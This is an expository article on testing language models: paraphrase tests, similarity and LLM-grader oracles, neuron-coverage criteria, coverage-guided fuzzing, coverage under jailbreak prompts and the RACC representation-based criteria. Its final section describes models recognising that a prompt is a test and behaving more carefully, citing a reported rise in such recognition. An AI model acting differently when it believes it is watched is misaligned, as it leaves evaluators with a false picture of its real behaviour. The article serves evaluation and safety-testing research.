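The original answer was wrong in 29% of these tests, but only about a fifth of that 29% failed. A model that gives a wrong answer for a sentence often gives the same wrong answer for its paraphrase. Paraphrase tests therefore measure consistency much better than correctness.

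Failed tests can be false alarms too. The team checked 967 of them by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They took about three from every combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of failure counted as much as common ones. The share of real faults among all failed tests could therefore be different.

The alteration itself was the most common cause of false alarms. One misspelling changed "the capital of Chile" to "the apitpul of Chile", which may no longer be recognisable. Synonyms can also cause false alarms. Replacing "great" with "superb" should keep a film review positive, but a model that rates sentiment on a scale may rightly give the review a higher score.

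### Deciding whether two answers agree

For answers in free text, Cho and colleagues used a small network that turns each answer into a list of numbers, and compared the lists by cosine similarity:

```
similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)
```

Here a · b multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Lists that point in the same direction score 1. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1 and score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. The team required a score above 0.8 where the answers should agree and used a limit of 0.4 where they should differ. It chose limits that kept 75% of the real faults in a trial, accepting the loss of the rest to reduce false alarms.

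The comparison still made mistakes. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because a model said in two different ways that the answer was unknown. When asked how Charles II was related to Charles I, a model could correctly say "son" once and "successor" the next time. The score can also miss a real contradiction, since a sentence and its denial share nearly all their words. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later article about the same experiments, concludes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. A tester who relies on the score therefore needs to test it too.

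Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, because the models usually choose tokens partly at random. Cho and colleagues reran each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Counting the first run, 62% of the tests failed at least six times out of ten, and 28% failed every time.

False alarms can also repeat, however. Among those caused by a bad alteration, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. The flaw is in the altered question, so it is present in every run. The team repeated only tests that had already failed, so the figures don't show how many of the tests that passed would fail on a second try.

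A tester can instead ask another language model to grade the answers. Such a grader can accept both "son" and "successor", which a similarity score may not. But it makes its own mistakes, and these matter more as the tested model improves:

```
reported failure rate = w · s + (1 − w) · r
```

Here w is the share of answers that are wrong, s is the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects, and r is the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose s is 90% and r is 5%. If 5% of the answers are wrong, the reported failure rate is 9.25%, and just over half of those failures are false alarms. If the tested model improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, the reported rate falls to 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of those failures are false alarms.

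To estimate s and r, someone has to label a sample of answers, including some that the grader accepted. The grader may also make the same errors as the tested model if both were trained on similar data. Cho and colleagues note a related weakness in their study, where Hermes 2 generated many of the altered inputs and was also one of the models tested.

### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

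Coverage criteria don't judge answers, so free text is less of an obstacle for them. The tester does have to decide what to count. Modern language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The attention module computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query q, a key k and a value v, and combines them:

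```
attention = softmax(q · kᵀ / √d) · v
```

How well one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first takes in. Here, d is the number of entries in a key.

Ren and colleagues count four sets of outputs in each block as neurons. Two come from the attention module: the combined results of its parallel parts, called heads, and the final output calculated from them. The other two are the feed-forward module's middle layer and its output. They leave out queries, keys and values because they consider these intermediate steps, but they suggest that future criteria should include them.

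Each neuron produces an activation for every token, and the team averages these over the input. This makes inputs of different lengths comparable but can hide strong activity on a few tokens. If a neuron outputs 0.9 on one token and 0 on three others, its average is 0.225, so it counts as inactive at a threshold of 0.25.

The study tests seven criteria: neuron coverage, multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage, NLC, NLC+, and the 2023 measure of cause-and-effect links between neurons. NLC uses all the inputs, while NLC+ is a version that skips any input that would lower the score. The study tests neuron coverage with three thresholds and multisection coverage with three numbers of sections, which makes 11 variants in all.

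The six models range from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters (weights and biases), through BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 to LLaMA, with 7 billion. They date from 2018 to 2023 and are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The team also cut most inputs off at 128 tokens. Four of the six tasks are classification: sorting news, judging film reviews, matching questions that mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For these, an added output layer gives a label, so much of the study avoids the free-text problem. The other two are translation and summarisation.

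### Coverage from errors and from harmless noise

Ren and colleagues tested whether inputs that cause errors raise coverage more than other new inputs do, a comparison missing from DeepGauge's experiments. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each, one that changed the model's answer and one that did not. In a question-matching example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the answer, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it.

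The table shows how many percentage points each set of copies added to coverage. GPT-2 and LLaMA are decoder models, which produce text one token at a time. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoder models, which read a whole text at once.

| Criterion | Decoders: harmless copies | Decoders: erroneous copies | Encoders: harmless copies | Encoders: erroneous copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
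| Multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Cause-and-effect links | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The team gives a headline figure of 0.32% for the extra coverage that erroneous copies added over harmless ones. Its detailed results give 0.28%, and its published table of increases works out at about 0.23 percentage points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because all three figures are small compared with the average of about 4.6 points that harmless copies added.

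A few criteria did respond to errors. For decoders, neuron coverage at the highest threshold rose more than twice as much with erroneous copies. The measure of cause-and-effect links also showed a statistically reliable difference for every type of model, though never more than half a point. Even so, a rise in coverage gives a tester little reason to think that the new inputs are failures.

### Coverage and variety

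The criteria were better at recognising varied test sets. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different inputs with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample of them. They expected the original set to score highest, a large altered set next, and an altered set of 5,000 lowest. For classification, they report this order in 26 of 33 configurations (11 variants, each applied to LLaMA-2, BERT and T5).

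One of those 26 looks like a mistake, because NLC+ for T5 was 0.479 on the original set and 0.481 on the large altered set. The expected order did not hold there, so the correct count is 25. For translation and summarisation, the order held in 18 of 22 configurations. The expected order assumes that altered copies are less varied than the originals, which Kim and colleagues dispute for images.

Boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage and the measure of cause-and-effect links ordered the three sets correctly every time. Neuron coverage failed mostly when it had already reached its maximum. At a threshold of 0.25, all three sets covered 100% of BERT's neurons.

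A further test examined how coverage responds to the balance between classes. It compared 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose from each set to the next in 30 of 33 configurations. The second increase is more informative because the last two sets are the same size. For LLaMA-2, boundary coverage rose from 31.3% to 32.7% when the added inputs came from the same class, and to 45.0% when they came from another class.

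A tester with labels can check this balance by counting them, without a coverage criterion. Coverage would be more useful for open-ended requests, which have no fixed list of classes, but this experiment included only classification.

### Steering a search for failures

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. They started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The table shows how many of the new texts changed the model's answer in the classification tasks, and how long the guided searches took.

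| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not reported |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

Using all three criteria raised the success rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract reports the same gain, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which doesn't match the results. The guided search found 29% more failures, but neuron coverage by itself added almost nothing.

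A random search could probably find 2,045 failures too, by generating about 12,900 texts instead of 10,000. We can't tell which search would be faster, because we don't have a time for the random one. As with TensorFuzz, some of the extra failures could come from accumulated changes rather than from coverage. Others could be texts whose meaning has changed, so the new answer is right.

For translation and summarisation, the team measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how closely a text's wording matches a reference. Random changes lowered BLEU by 7.11%, while the search guided by all three criteria lowered it by 10.65% but took more than two hours. A larger fall doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because a good translation can use different words from the reference.

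### Coverage of harmful requests

Safety testing again provides something like a label, because a well-trained model should refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether jailbreaks change coverage in four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters.

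They left out multisection coverage and surprise adequacy, which need activations from all the training data. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 requests took 5.2 terabytes. For the other criteria, they began with 1,500 ordinary requests and added 500 of another kind. The table shows how much coverage grew on average in the attention modules. The figures for plain harmful requests are averages of the published results for each model.

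| Criterion | Paraphrases | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-10 neuron coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Number of top-1 patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| TensorFuzz's distance rule | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

The team prefers neuron coverage and top-10 neuron coverage because they grow little with paraphrases, grow more with jailbreaks, and vary least between models. The number of patterns depends mostly on the number of inputs, as it did for photographs. Adding 500 requests to 1,500 increases the number of inputs by 33.3%, and the number of patterns grew by almost exactly that much for both paraphrases and jailbreaks.

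These results don't show that coverage detects a failure of the model's safeguards. Jailbreak prompts also raised coverage in the two models without safety training. One of them, Pythia-12B, had the largest rise in neuron coverage (24.1%), although it had no trained refusals for the prompts to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions may explain part of the effect in such models. They also measured coverage at the last token of the request, before the model began its answer. They included no set with 500 new ordinary requests, which would show how much coverage rises with any new material.

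They also used activation features to sort requests into ordinary ones and jailbreaks, and reported an average accuracy of 93.61%. That may be too low for everyday use, because if the detector is equally accurate on both kinds of request and one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak, only about 1.4% of the requests it flags will be jailbreaks.

### Criteria built on internal representations

Most neurons in a language model have little to do with safety, so a harmless request on a new subject can raise coverage as much as a useful test does. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the relevant part. They run 100 harmful requests through a model, record the states of its middle layers, and use principal component analysis to find 64 directions along which those states vary. A new request then gets a score for each direction:

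```
score = v · (h − μ)
```

Here h is the model's state for the new request, μ is the average state for the 100 harmful ones, and v is the direction. Suppose μ is (2, 1), v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (7, 6). The difference h − μ is (5, 5), so the score is 3 + 4 = 7. The simplest of the six criteria measures the share of directions on which at least one test scores above 5, so this request would cover that direction. The other criteria count the strongest directions for each request, ranges of scores, pairs of directions, clusters of states, and states far from the centre of their cluster.

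The team tested three models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the average change in coverage on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests in 44 categories. Some of the averages were calculated from the results for each criterion.

| Requests added | RACC's six criteria | Five neuron-based criteria |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Paraphrases | 1.7% | 7.8% |
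| Harmless requests | 0.8% | 21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% |

Neuron-based coverage rose most for harmless requests, which are the least useful tests of refusal. RACC coverage barely rose for them. This is a clear improvement, though RACC's design makes it likely because its directions come from differences among harmful requests.

RACC's advantage in recognising successful jailbreaks is smaller. For Vicuna, one of the three models, jailbreaks and other harmful requests each raised coverage by 7.6%. In a separate test using sets of 100 requests, coverage rose steadily as the sets spanned two, five and then ten categories of harm. This result supports using RACC to check whether a safety test set is varied.

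The choice of the first 100 requests limits what RACC can measure. Spread evenly over 44 categories, they give only two or three examples of each, and RACC may barely detect a type of harm that is missing from them. The 64 directions are also a large share of the 99 that 100 requests can define, so some probably reflect chance differences in wording.

The score also depends on which way v points, and principal component analysis doesn't determine that direction. If v pointed the other way, the example would score −7 and cover nothing. Wei and colleagues describe the score as a magnitude, and ignoring the minus sign would solve the problem. Their program may do this, but the published formula keeps the sign.

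### When a model recognises a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves in testing as it does in use. A language model may detect that a prompt is a test, for example from an artificial scenario or a familiar question format, and respond more carefully than it otherwise would. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

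Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 2% of tests, testers would measure a failure rate of 9.8%. If it recognised 20.6%, they would measure 7.9%, although its behaviour in real use hadn't changed. The distortion could be smaller, because recognising a test doesn't always change the model's answer. Paraphrasing the prompts wouldn't remove it, since the model may recognise both versions as tests.

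Activations could help if a model's internal state differed between prompts it treats as tests and those it treats as real. A developer could look for a direction that separates the two, as RACC does for harmful requests. But test prompts also tend to differ from real ones in length, subject and style, and the direction could reflect any of these. Zhou and colleagues' results on models without safety training show that an internal difference between two sets of prompts can have more than one explanation.

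To validate such a reading, a developer would need pairs of prompts that differ only in the clues that give away a test, and would have to try the reading on kinds of test not used to find it. The developer could then weaken the direction inside the model and see whether the model's answers change. If they don't, the reading may be accurate and still not help predict how the model would behave outside the test. Outside testers could run these checks only if the developer gave them access to the model's activations.
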